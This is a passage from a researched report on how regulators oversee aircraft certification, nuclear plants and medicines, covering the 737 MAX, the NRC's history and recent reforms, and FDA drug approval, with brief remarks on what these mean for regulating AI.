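Most of the case for an aircraft's safety comes from analysing its design. In Bloomfield and Rushby's account, engineers first describe the conditions the system will meet, including how its sensors can fail, and how it should respond. They then look for hazards, circumstances that could lead to harm, and write safety requirements to eliminate or limit each one. They check that the requirements cover every hazard, then specify and build the system and verify that it meets the requirements. Finally, they set out the full safety argument and its evidence so that others can challenge it.

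Redundancy allows engineers to reach the target with parts they can test. If each of two independent sensors has a one in 100,000 chance of failing in a given hour, the chance that both fail in that hour is one in 10 billion. Testers could support the figure for a single sensor with 300,000 failure-free hours, which is feasible if they run many sensors at once. But the multiplication works only if the failures are independent, and the same ice or maintenance error can disable both sensors. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that engineers cannot simply assume independence. The rules therefore also require that no single fault can cause a catastrophe.

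Software needs a different approach because it doesn't wear out. A programming error has no effect until particular circumstances arise, and then it can affect every copy at once. An industry standard called DO-178 sets out how to write and check the code, with stricter requirements where a failure would be more dangerous. A companion standard, ARP 4754, covers how to determine that danger. According to Levy and Perl, investigators have not attributed any recorded commercial crash to a failure in software developed and certified under DO-178.

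Engineers also rely on service records. A part that has flown for tens of millions of hours on an older model comes with evidence that no new part can have, which is one reason to modify an old design instead of starting again. The record is much less useful if the new model uses the part differently.

All of this depends on the engineers having thought of the hazard. Bloomfield and Rushby trace the failures of modern aircraft to requirements that did not deal with some hazard, rather than to systems that failed to meet their requirements. They give the 737 MAX crashes as an egregious example. They also doubt that this method can easily be applied to general-purpose AI models, because nobody understands in detail how a trained model works or knows everything people will use it for. Developers have to rely on black-box tests, which Bloomfield and Rushby think give very low confidence.

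### How delegation works

The FAA has far too few engineers to check every analysis and drawing for an airliner. View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*, a travel blog post, reports roughly 400 FAA certification engineers and 40,000 to 45,000 Boeing engineers. The FAA has historically assigned fewer than 100 engineers directly to Boeing. These figures are rough, but even a large error would leave the FAA far outnumbered.

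The FAA therefore delegates much of the work. For decades it appointed individual engineers at the manufacturers, who reported their findings to FAA staff. In 2005 it created Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), under which it authorises a whole unit within a company, and the company selects and manages the unit's members. Boeing's unit began work under ODA in 2009. Its members legally represent the FAA when they decide whether a design or an aircraft meets the rules, but Boeing employs them. The FAA decides which findings to delegate, and supervises and audits the unit.

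One argument for relying on the manufacturer's staff is that they know the design best. Another is that most findings are routine, and delegating them gives FAA engineers more time for flight controls and less work on cabin fittings. The danger is that the person deciding whether an aircraft is ready works for a company that loses money when approval is delayed.

### The 737 MAX

Boeing launched the MAX in 2011 to compete with a more efficient Airbus. The new model's larger engines, mounted further forward and higher, tended to push the nose up in some conditions, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS pushed it down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, without any command from the pilots.

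The aircraft had two of these angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. A single false reading could therefore make MCAS push the nose down in normal flight, and do so again after the pilots had corrected it. During development, Boeing extended the system to lower speeds and let it move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. The company assumed that pilots would react to a malfunction within about four seconds. One of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to react in a simulator and judged the outcome catastrophic.

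*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) reconstructs three flights on which MCAS activated. On 28 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered it on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. A third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, told the crew to cut the power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. The captain did not record this step in the maintenance log. The next day MCAS pushed the same aircraft's nose down more than 20 times, and it crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 another false reading triggered MCAS four times on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157.

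The FAA's oversight of the MAX in service failed between the two crashes. In November 2018 the FAA ordered airlines to remind pilots how to deal with a runaway stabiliser, but the order did not mention MCAS. In December its analysts estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. China was the first country to ground the MAX after the second crash. The FAA grounded it on 13 March 2019, after most other regulators, and did not clear it to fly again until November 2020.

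### What the FAA knew

Boeing told the FAA about MCAS but presented it as a small addition to an existing system. Boeing later made MCAS more powerful. FAA test pilots learned of the change, but the Transportation Department's inspector general found that key FAA certification engineers did not know about it, and neither did the officials who decided how much training pilots would need. The FAA had also delegated approval of the safety assessment covering MCAS to Boeing's own unit.

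Boeing had a strong financial reason to play down MCAS, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for the MAX. At Boeing's request, the FAA agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In January 2021, Boeing admitted in a settlement with the Justice Department that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training officials about the system.

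The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated the 737 MAX for 18 months and collected an estimated 600,000 pages of records. According to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020), the main factors the committee identified included production pressure, faulty design assumptions, a culture of concealment, and the conflict of interest among Boeing employees who acted for the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey of these employees, 39% of respondents reported undue pressure. The committee described the FAA's oversight as grossly insufficient and a result of regulatory capture. Boeing and the FAA had both suggested that the certification complied with the regulations, but the committee considered two crashes of a compliant aircraft proof that the regulatory system itself was flawed.

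The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report. A panel appointed by the transportation secretary viewed the system more favorably, concluding in January 2020 that delegation was effective and should continue.

We can partly reconcile the two reviews by asking whether government engineers would have caught the flaw. Their salaries would not have depended on Boeing, so they would have had more reason to question a system that relied on one sensor. But the FAA test pilots who knew about the stronger version did not stop it, and nobody at the FAA could consider a simulator result that Boeing had not shared. Taking the work away from Boeing's staff would probably have helped, but only if Boeing also had to disclose what it knew.

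### The 2020 reform law

Congress addressed both problems in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including changes to systems that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve individual members of the delegated units, and it can fine companies whose managers interfere with them. It must also check the assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates findings on a critical design feature.

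The law also set up an expert panel on delegation, which reported in February 2024. By then Boeing had reorganised its unit so that members' ordinary managers had less power over them. Patient Safety Learning's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes* (2024) notes that the panel found Boeing could still retaliate against members, particularly through pay and the order in which it furloughed staff. The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of them addressed to Boeing.

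Approval has become much more demanding. The FAA certified the smallest MAX, the MAX 7, in August 2026 after almost a decade of review. The FAA (2026) reported that it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments, crew alerts and human factors, the study of how people interact with machines. In October it approved the MAX 10, the first airliner certified under the full requirements of the 2020 law, according to CAPA's *US FAA certifies 737 MAX 10* (2026). The MAX 10 has an improved angle-of-attack system.

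Boeing had introduced the MAX 10 in 2017, and by the time it was approved, customers were waiting for 1,555 of them. The law was only one cause of the delay. The FAA also required a new engine anti-ice system for the MAX 7, because the old one could overheat the engine inlet and weaken the structure around it.

### The door plug and the production cap

On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon. The panel, called a door plug, filled an opening for an exit the airline did not need. Nobody died. Four bolts meant to hold it in place were missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft, according to Infobae's *Boeing pagó una multa de USD 3,1 millones por fallas de seguridad* (2026). The FAA grounded 171 similar aircraft and limited Boeing to building 38 MAX aircraft a month.

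This time the fault arose in the factory, not from delegating the final certificate. In 2019 the FAA had stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft, so its own inspectors were signing them when the Alaska Airlines aircraft left the factory. By the end of assembly, cabin panels hid the place where the bolts should have been. Someone needed to notice they were missing earlier, on the production line, but the FAA was not watching it closely enough. In October 2024 the inspector general reported that the agency's audits were not comprehensive enough to find important faults there (Reuters, *US watchdog criticizes FAA oversight of Boeing production*).

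The FAA later fined Boeing $3.1 million, the most the law allowed, for hundreds of quality violations and for interfering with a delegated inspector. The inspector had concluded that one MAX did not meet the standards, but a Boeing employee from outside the unit pressed the inspector to approve it anyway to keep deliveries on schedule. The fine was a small fraction of the price of one 737. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had led a Senate investigation, told Reuters that Boeing could easily absorb such fines as a cost of doing business.

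The production cap hurt Boeing far more, because airlines pay most of the price of an aircraft on delivery. The FAA let Boeing raise output to 42 aircraft a month in October 2025 and to 47 in May 2026, after reviewing its production lines each time. Accounts differ on whether a formal cap remained after the first increase. AviationPros' *FAA Approves Boeing's Next Max Production Increase, CEO Ortberg Says* reported that the FAA had lifted it, while The Spokesman-Review's *Boeing wins FAA approval to ramp up 737 Max production* described output as still capped at 42. Either way, Boeing sought the FAA's agreement before each increase, which gave the agency more control over production than any fine.

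### What the FAA has handed back

The FAA stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for the larger 787 in 2022 because of production defects. In August 2023, FAA officials tried to return some of this work to Boeing. According to View from the Wing, the inspector general found that they had no objective criteria for doing so, that problems in 737 inspections were increasing, and that the decision on the 787 relied on just three inspections. The door-plug accident a few months later stopped the plan.

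The second attempt was more careful. From 29 September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft in alternating weeks. The FAA (2026) reported that, over eight months, production quality was comparable whether Boeing or the FAA issued the certificates. On 20 July 2026, it let Boeing resume issuing them for all aircraft of both types.

Alternating weeks made the comparison fairer, since the aircraft came from the same factories in the same period. But Boeing's staff knew that the FAA was comparing them with its own inspectors, so they had strong reason to be strict. The trial therefore can't show how they will behave years later, under pressure to deliver. It also tested only the checks on finished aircraft, but the 737 MAX crashes came from a bad design decision. The FAA's main argument for the change is that its inspectors can now spend more time on the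 production line. The missing bolts support that argument, provided the inspectors do spend their time there.

### Whether delegation is worth the risk

American passenger airlines had no major fatal crash between February 2009 and the collision near Washington in January 2025, and manufacturers' staff were making findings for the FAA throughout that time. This record makes it hard to argue that delegation is generally dangerous, but it does not prove that delegation makes flying safer, because better pilot training, maintenance and collision warnings also contributed. Europe's aviation regulator also relies on the staff of manufacturers it has approved.

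Without delegation, the FAA would have to hire thousands of specialists, many from the companies it regulates and probably for less pay. Until it had them, approvals would take longer and airlines would keep older aircraft longer, some of which lack newer safety equipment. A more realistic choice is to keep delegating routine findings and have government engineers examine whatever is new and could cause a catastrophe, as the FAA did with the MAX 7's flight controls.

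This still requires the FAA to recognise which features are new and dangerous, and it can easily miss one if the manufacturer plays it down. Aviation has some protection against such mistakes because designs change slowly and flight recorders help independent investigators work out what went wrong. But investigators can only start work after an accident, and the FAA did not ground the aircraft fitted with MCAS until two had crashed.

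## Nuclear power: licences, resident inspectors and the cost of caution

The US government supervises nuclear power plants more closely than it supervised Boeing's production line. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps at least two of its own inspectors at every plant. It also licenses civil reactors, which means a company needs its approval both to build a reactor and to start it up.

The main danger is heat. A reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms, and its operators can stop that reaction within seconds. But radioactive material in the used fuel keeps decaying, and at first it gives off about 7% of the heat the reactor makes at full power. If cooling fails, the fuel can melt and release radioactive material far beyond the site.

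### An agency that promoted what it regulated

Civil nuclear power grew out of the atomic bomb. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the US government a near monopoly on nuclear technology and put the new Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in charge. The aim was to keep the technology secret and build more weapons.

Congress opened the nuclear industry to private companies with a second Act in 1954. In *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946*, the NRC's historian, Walker (2000), attributes Congress's hurry mainly to fear of falling behind Britain and the Soviet Union. The new law required the AEC both to encourage a nuclear industry and to protect the public from it.

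The two duties soon conflicted. In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder, a reactor designed to make more fuel than it uses, within 30 miles of Detroit. The AEC's panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reported that it had too little information to be confident that the reactor could run safely there. According to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), the AEC withheld the report from the governor of Michigan and from the congressional committee that oversaw the agency. While the application was still under review, the AEC's chairman said he would attend the groundbreaking.

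The commissioners approved the reactor three to one, adding the word "conditional" to the permit. The reactor eventually ran, and in October 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant and some of the fuel melted, though nobody was hurt.

According to Walker, the AEC thought safety mattered but saw the industry's growth as more urgent. After the 1956 dispute, congressional staff considered a separate regulator but decided against it, mainly because they thought qualified people would be hard to recruit for purely regulatory work. Congress instead required the AEC to publish the advisory committee's reports and hold public hearings on every reactor.

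In 1971 the AEC, under pressure to license plants faster, again tried to keep safety test results from the public and even from Congress. Researchers in Idaho had drained the coolant from a model reactor core nine inches long and injected emergency water, but about 90% of it flowed out through the break without reaching the core. The model differed from a real reactor in many ways, and larger tests later in the decade went much better. But when news of the 1971 results came out, it strengthened the suspicion that the agency cared more about promoting nuclear power than about safety.

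By then supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed that the two jobs belonged in different agencies. President Ford signed the law separating them on 11 October 1974, and the NRC opened the following January (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). Research and promotion went to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy.

### The case a company must make

Traditionally, a company needs a construction permit to build a reactor, then an operating licence before it can load fuel. Since 1989, companies have also been able to apply for a single combined licence, and to choose a design the NRC has already certified.

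Either way, the company must submit a safety analysis, usually thousands of pages long. In it, the company describes the plant and the earthquakes and floods that could hit the site. For each of a list of possible accidents, such as the sudden break of the largest cooling pipe, it also calculates what would happen if an important safety component failed at the same time. After a pipe break, for example, the metal casing around the fuel must stay below 2,200°F (about 1,200°C). The NRC's engineers check the analysis and question the company about it, and people who live nearby can contest the application at a hearing.

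Real accidents don't always match those on the list. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, a stuck valve and a series of mistakes by confused operators melted part of a core. Engineers now also estimate the probability of many combinations of failures. The NRC's benchmark is no more than one damaged core per 10,000 years of reactor operation. At that rate, the United States, with about 95 reactors, would have one damaged core roughly every 105 years.

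### Inspectors who work at the plant

In 1974 the AEC tried stationing government inspectors permanently at plants. The NRC adopted the idea and had 20 of these resident inspectors in 1978. After Three Mile Island it expanded the programme to every operating site by 1981, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*.

Resident inspectors read the control-room logs, watch tests and repairs, and check whether the company has fixed the faults it recorded. Employees can also bring safety concerns to them in person. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) requires the company to give inspectors immediate access to the plant, equivalent to that of regular employees. A later text of the rule, on FindLaw, also forbids the company from announcing an inspector's arrival.

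The inspectors report to managers at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and they tell the plant's operators about serious problems at once. Living near the plant and seeing the same people every day could make them too sympathetic to the company. The NRC's *Backgrounder on NRC Resident Inspectors Program* lists the precautions against this. Inspectors must disclose existing relationships with plant staff, the agency discourages them from socialising with employees, and they must leave the plant after seven years at most. They also inspect other plants, which lets them compare their own plant with others.

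The drawback of rotation is that inspectors have to move on when they have just learned a plant's weak points. In 1997 the commissioners asked their staff to weigh objectivity against experience in setting the length of assignments. The staff reported that resident inspectors had become less experienced on average and that more were leaving each year (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 1997).

### The power to close a plant

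The NRC can order a company to shut a reactor immediately. In March 1987 it closed both reactors at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. The reactors stayed closed for about two years, which cost the owner far more than the fine it also had to pay.

The NRC was less firm with the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In autumn 2001 its staff suspected cracks in the reactor's lid and drafted an order to shut the plant by the end of the year. The owner asked for more time, and the NRC let the plant run until mid-February. Workers then found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid, leaving a lining less than half an inch thick to hold in the pressure. The NRC's inspector general concluded that a wish to limit the owner's costs had strongly influenced the delay. Resident inspectors had been at the plant for years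 while the corrosion spread, so access alone did not ensure that anyone checked the lid properly.

### Peer inspection and shared liability

After Three Mile Island, utilities also saw that one company's mistake could ruin them all. Within months they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects each plant, usually every two years, with teams that include engineers from other utilities. INPO tells the utility's chief executive the plant's grade but does not publish it. A poor grade embarrasses the executive in front of peers and can raise the plant's insurance premiums.

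Confidentiality encourages plant staff to speak openly, but it keeps outsiders from judging whether INPO is strict enough. Joseph Rees, whose book *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) is the main study of INPO, considers it a success but thinks it depends on the NRC. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant for years, but the plant's owner had done little. After the NRC shut the plant, INPO pressed the owner's board to act, and the owner's top executives left.

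Liability law gives utilities another reason to watch each other. In the 1950s private insurers would cover a reactor for up to $60 million, far less than a serious accident might cost. General Electric threatened to stop work on a reactor it was building unless the government helped. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 added $500 million of government cover. According to Walker, the act's sponsor chose that figure rather arbitrarily.

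The industry now provides the cover itself. As of 2024, each reactor had $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, reactor owners must contribute up to about $166 million for each reactor they own. The total is about $16 billion, and the companies owe nothing beyond it, though Congress can decide to pay more. By comparison, Japan's government estimated in 2016 that compensation and clean-up outside the Fukushima plant would cost 13.5 trillion yen, then about $120 billion.

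*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points out that a cap on liability does not reduce the harm an accident can do. But it weakens the owner's reason to prevent the worst accidents, the problem Shavell described, and so strengthens the case for strict licensing.

### Japan before Fukushima

Japan kept promotion and regulation together for much longer. Its Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, founded in 2001, was part of the economy ministry, which promoted nuclear power. Officials moved between the ministry's promotional and regulatory offices.

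On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant off from the power grid, and a tsunami about 14 metres high then flooded its emergency generators. The plant's defences were designed for a wave of less than 6 metres. Three reactors lost cooling and melted down, and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes.

Japan's parliament set up an independent commission, which interviewed more than 1,100 people and reported in July 2012. It called the Fukushima accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, TEPCO. The safety agency and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami that reached the level of the site could cut off all electricity to the plant, but the agency did not make TEPCO act. In the 1990s another government safety body had asked utilities to help it write a justification for not preparing for a long power cut.

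After the attacks of September 2001, the NRC ordered American plants to prepare for losing power and cooling over a large area, and it told Japanese officials about the measures. The commission also found that the agency had not passed these measures on to the utilities, and it thought they might have prevented the accident.

This is strong evidence that a captured regulator left a known danger in place, but TEPCO's own choices mattered too. The Onagawa plant was closer to the earthquake and shut down safely. Another utility had built it on higher ground under the same regulatory system. In 2012 Japan moved nuclear regulation to a new authority outside the economy ministry.

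### How much of the cost comes from regulation

The most serious criticism of the NRC is that it made reactors so slow and expensive to build that American companies almost stopped building them. Between 1954 and 1978 the United States authorised 133 reactors that companies later completed. Only two reactors authorised since then have entered commercial operation, according to the Federal Register's *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), an executive order by President Trump.

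The timing complicates this argument. Utilities later cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978, and the NRC did not exist until 1975. Demand for electricity was growing more slowly than utilities had expected, and high interest rates made long projects very expensive. Safety rules were also becoming much stricter, so we can't tell from the collapse in orders how much each cause contributed.

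Studies of construction costs disagree. The physicist Bernard Cohen, a supporter of nuclear power, argued in *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990) that stricter and constantly changing rules had quadrupled the cost of a plant after inflation. By his figures, a large plant typically cost $170 million in the early 1970s and $1.7 billion in 1983, while consumer prices rose by a factor of 2.2. The real cost therefore rose by a factor of about 4.5. By his estimate, regulation explained nearly all of that increase, so bad management could explain little of it.

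Eash-Gates and colleagues reached a different conclusion in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (2020), which breaks down the cost of American plants by component. More than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect costs, such as engineering and the supervision of workers. The cost of the containment building, the thick shell around the reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of the rise. However, some of the extra engineering and supervision was a response to regulation, so the study doesn't isolate regulation's share of the increase.

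Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, found that costs rose much less outside the United States and fell in South Korea. Reactors therefore need not become steadily more expensive, although South Korea's figures come from its own industry. Building the same design repeatedly probably helped, and this is easier when the rules stay the same.

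Faster licensing would probably help less than its advocates hope, judging by the two reactors that did enter operation, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. The NRC took almost four years to approve them. The first was not finished until 2023 and the second until 2024, and the cost more than doubled to over $30 billion. The builders started with an unfinished design, factory-made sections arrived with defects, and the reactor supplier went bankrupt. An 18-month review would have saved more than two years but would not have prevented those problems.

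Excessive caution can also cause deaths, since the alternative to a reactor is often a coal or gas plant. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) estimated that Germany's closure of working reactors caused about 1,100 additional deaths a year, mainly because coal plants replaced them and polluted the air. The study concerns closures, but slow licensing can have the same effect if it prevents reactors from being built.

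### The push for faster licences

Congress had begun to act on these complaints before Trump's order. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 directed the NRC to regulate efficiently and not to limit the benefits of nuclear power unnecessarily. It also reduced fees for companies developing advanced reactors.

The executive order of 23 May 2025 went much further. It gave the NRC 18 months to rewrite its regulations. It also told the agency to decide on new reactors within 18 months and on extending the life of existing ones within a year. If the agency misses a deadline, a cap limits the hourly fees it can charge the applicant. The order also called for staff cuts and reduced the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to the legal minimum.

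A second order bypassed the NRC for test reactors. It directed the Department of Energy to bring at least three advanced reactors to criticality, the point at which a chain reaction sustains itself, by 4 July 2026. The department authorises these reactors itself by approving a safety analysis and then checking that the plant and its staff are ready. Four reactors met the deadline, the last on the morning of 4 July, according to POWER's *Aalo Atomics’ Test Reactor Reaches Criticality at INL* (2026).

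This was fast, given that one of the sites had been empty nine months earlier. But the reactors reached criticality at almost zero power, which tests the physics of the core and reveals little about cooling, the main hazard in a working plant. Valar Atomics, one of the developers, said in POWER's *Valar Atomic’s Ward 250 Becomes Second Reactor to Go Critical* (2026) that only running at power would prove the engineering.

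The programme also has a department that promotes nuclear power judge reactors' safety, as the AEC did. These are small test reactors, and a commercial version still needs an NRC licence. But in October 2026 the NRC finalised a rule that lets applicants reuse the department's test data. The NRC says it will still review every application independently, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. Reusing data from a sound test saves time, but a weak test could now lead both the department and the NRC to misjudge a reactor's safety.

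### Results and objections by late 2026

The NRC has sped up. In the year after Executive Order 14300, it approved construction of TerraPower's advanced reactor in Wyoming, allowed the closed Palisades plant in Michigan to restart, and renewed 18 operating licences, according to POWER's *How Trump’s EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026). One renewal took less than 12 months, a record. The agency also finished a new licensing framework for advanced designs 21 months before Congress's deadline. In July, however, its chairman, Ho Nieh, was aiming to send the commission a final version of the main rewrite of the licensing rules around the end of 2026 or early in 2027, after the order's deadline of 23 November (POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*).

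The NRC is doing this work with fewer experienced people. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told the Senate in May 2026 that the agency had lost 510 employees in 16 months and hired 59, according to FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*. *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has* (Nilsen, 2026) reports that officials also proposed cutting annual inspection hours by 40% without reducing the number of resident inspectors. In April the NRC decided to phase out the mock terrorist attacks its own staff ran to test plants' guards.

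*NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that, under a rule published in November, licence renewals would no longer go to the advisory committee. The committee would also lose its right to recommend new safety rules and get an answer within 90 days. Nieh said the change would focus the committee's expertise on new and important safety questions.

Critics worry most about the NRC's independence. In June 2025 Trump fired Commissioner Christopher Hanson, who had spoken publicly about the importance of that independence. An Energy Department lawyer later told colleagues to assume that the NRC would do whatever they told it to, according to records described in *DOGE goes nuclear*, a ProPublica investigation in Grist. Nieh has defended the agency's autonomy, but has also argued that rising demand for power requires quicker decisions (Acharya 2026,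 *‘Independence does not mean isolation’*).

The NRC's proposed radiation rules suggest that it has kept some independence. In his order, Trump called the assumption that every dose of radiation carries some risk unscientific. Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026) explains that the agency reviewed the evidence and kept that assumption. But the agency also proposed to drop the requirement that plants keep doses as low as reasonably achievable, which the order had also criticised.

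Accidents are too rare to show soon whether the changes are safe. If every American reactor just met the NRC's benchmark, a core would be damaged somewhere in the country about once every 105 years on average, and if the risk then tripled, about once every 35 years. Inspectors' findings could reveal a decline in safety much sooner, but fewer hours of inspection would probably produce fewer findings even if the plants were getting worse. In a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) in September, two senior Democrats in Congress asked the NRC how it would detect such a decline and what would make it restore a rule it had dropped.

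## Medicines and vaccines: approval before sale and testing in state laboratories

Drug regulators have more direct evidence than nuclear regulators, who have to rely mainly on engineering analysis because reactor accidents are so rare. A company can give a new medicine to thousands of volunteers and compare them with people who did not take it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires evidence from such trials before a company may sell a new drug. For many vaccines, officials also review each batch and sometimes test samples in a state laboratory.

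### How disasters widened the state's role

In 1901, thirteen children in St. Louis died of tetanus after doctors gave them a diphtheria treatment made from the blood of an infected horse. Congress responded with the Biologics Control Act of 1902. According to the FDA's *Science and the Regulation of Biological Products* (2002), the act required producers of vaccines and similar products to hold an annual licence and let government inspectors into their factories.

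Makers of ordinary drugs had far more freedom. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began selling a raspberry-flavoured liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for bacterial infections. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell but not its toxicity. The law did not require safety tests or forbid the sale of a toxic drug (Ballentine 1981, *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*). The FDA could seize the medicine only because the company had called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol. Almost all of the agency's 239 field inspectors and chemists joined the search for it. They and local officials recovered about 234 of the 240 gallons, but the rest killed more than 100 people.

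A bill to strengthen the drug law had been stuck in Congress for five years, and the deaths helped it pass. Under the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, a company had to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it. If the FDA did not object within a fixed period, the company could start selling the drug.

The next disaster involved a vaccine that the government had licensed. On 12 April 1955 researchers announced that Jonas Salk's polio vaccine had succeeded in a large trial, and the Public Health Service, which then regulated vaccines, licensed six manufacturers. The manufacturers made the vaccine by growing live poliovirus and killing it with formaldehyde. Two weeks later, children given vaccine from one of them, Cutter Laboratories, began to develop polio.

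The Public Health Service's *Technical Report on Poliomyelitis Vaccine* (1955) counted 69 polio cases, 59 of them paralytic, within about a month among some 409,000 people who had received Cutter's vaccine. That was 17 cases per 100,000 people, compared with fewer than one per 100,000 for the other manufacturers combined. *Current and next-generation formulation strategies for inactivated polio vaccines to lower costs* puts the final toll higher, at 164 people paralysed and 10 dead.

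Officials had released most batches after reading the manufacturers' test records, and had finished their own tests for live virus on only about half. The records covered only the batches that companies wanted to sell, so officials did not know how many others had failed. Manufacturers had often found live virus after the formaldehyde should have killed it. As with Boeing's flight-control software, the regulator judged from an incomplete record. The Public Health Service then demanded better tests, watched the factories more closely and created a larger division to regulate vaccines.

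The FDA did better with thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of European babies. Starting in 1960, FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey repeatedly turned down the application to sell it in the United States because she found the safety evidence inadequate. But the company could still distribute the drug as an experiment, and doctors gave it to more than 20,000 Americans, 624 of them pregnant. Ten children were born with defects as a result, and thalidomide from Europe harmed another seven American children.

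Congress closed that gap in 1962. Companies now needed the FDA's permission to test a drug on people, and they could not sell it until the FDA actively approved it. They also had to provide "substantial evidence" that it worked. The evidence requirement did not address thalidomide's danger, which was unrelated to whether the drug worked, but public alarm over thalidomide won enough votes in Congress for a much broader law.

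### How a drug gets approved

A company first tests a new drug on animals. It then sends the FDA the results, details of how it makes the drug, and a plan for testing it on people. The FDA has 30 days to block the plan.

Human trials normally have three phases. In Phase I, the company gives the drug to a few dozen people, usually healthy volunteers, to see how the body handles it and which doses are toxic. In Phase II, the company gives it to up to several hundred patients to look for signs that it works. In Phase III, the company randomly assigns patients, usually several hundred to a few thousand, to the drug or a comparison treatment, so that any large difference in outcomes is probably due to the drug.

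The company then submits a dossier with the trial results, the manufacturing data and a proposed label. FDA doctors and statisticians reanalyse the data, and inspectors may visit the factory and the hospitals that ran the trials. The agency sometimes asks a committee of outside experts for advice, which it does not have to follow. It then approves the drug or tells the company what is missing.

After approval, the FDA collects reports of side effects and can require more trials, change the label or take the drug off the market.

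The company therefore runs the experiments and the state judges them. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) explain why this division of labour works reasonably well for drugs, though they doubt the approval system would suit frontier AI without major changes. Regulators know which trials are under way, because companies must register the drug and work with hospitals and outside scientists. This makes it hard for a company to hide a whole trial, whereas Boeing could keep a simulator result to itself. Drug companies also earn most of their profit from new products, so they have good reason to be honest with an agency that will judge the next one.

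The threat of refusal also leads companies to run larger trials than they otherwise would, because the FDA usually wants stronger evidence than they would need to convince themselves. These trials, rather than the FDA's review, account for most of the system's cost. But companies still design the trials, and they may choose a weak comparison treatment or stop before a slow-acting harm appears.

### What trials before sale can miss

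Even an honest and well-designed trial will usually miss a rare harm. Suppose a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000, and 3,000 patients take it during the trials. Each patient has a 0.9999 chance of escaping the harm, so the chance that all of them escape it is

0.9999^3000 ≈ e^(−0.3) ≈ 0.74.

If a drug causes liver failure in 1 in 10,000 people who take it, there is a 74% chance that trials in which 3,000 patients take it will not produce a single case. If only half of the 3,000 patients take the drug and the rest take a placebo, the chance rises to 86%. If two million people take the drug after approval, about 200 of them will suffer liver failure.

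To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, the company would need to give the drug to about 30,000 people. Even then, doctors might attribute a single case to coincidence. Trials of that size are possible but rare. The main COVID-19 vaccine trials had 30,000 to 40,000 participants, but they were still too small to reveal the clotting disorder that AstraZeneca's vaccine caused in very roughly one recipient in 100,000. Doctors noticed it in early 2021, after millions of people had received the vaccine.

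Larger trials would catch more of these harms, but they would take longer and cost more, and some companies would drop useful drugs for rare diseases. Regulators therefore accept that some dangers will appear only after approval. This makes monitoring after sale essential, although it depends on busy doctors noticing a pattern and reporting it.

### Testing vaccines batch by batch

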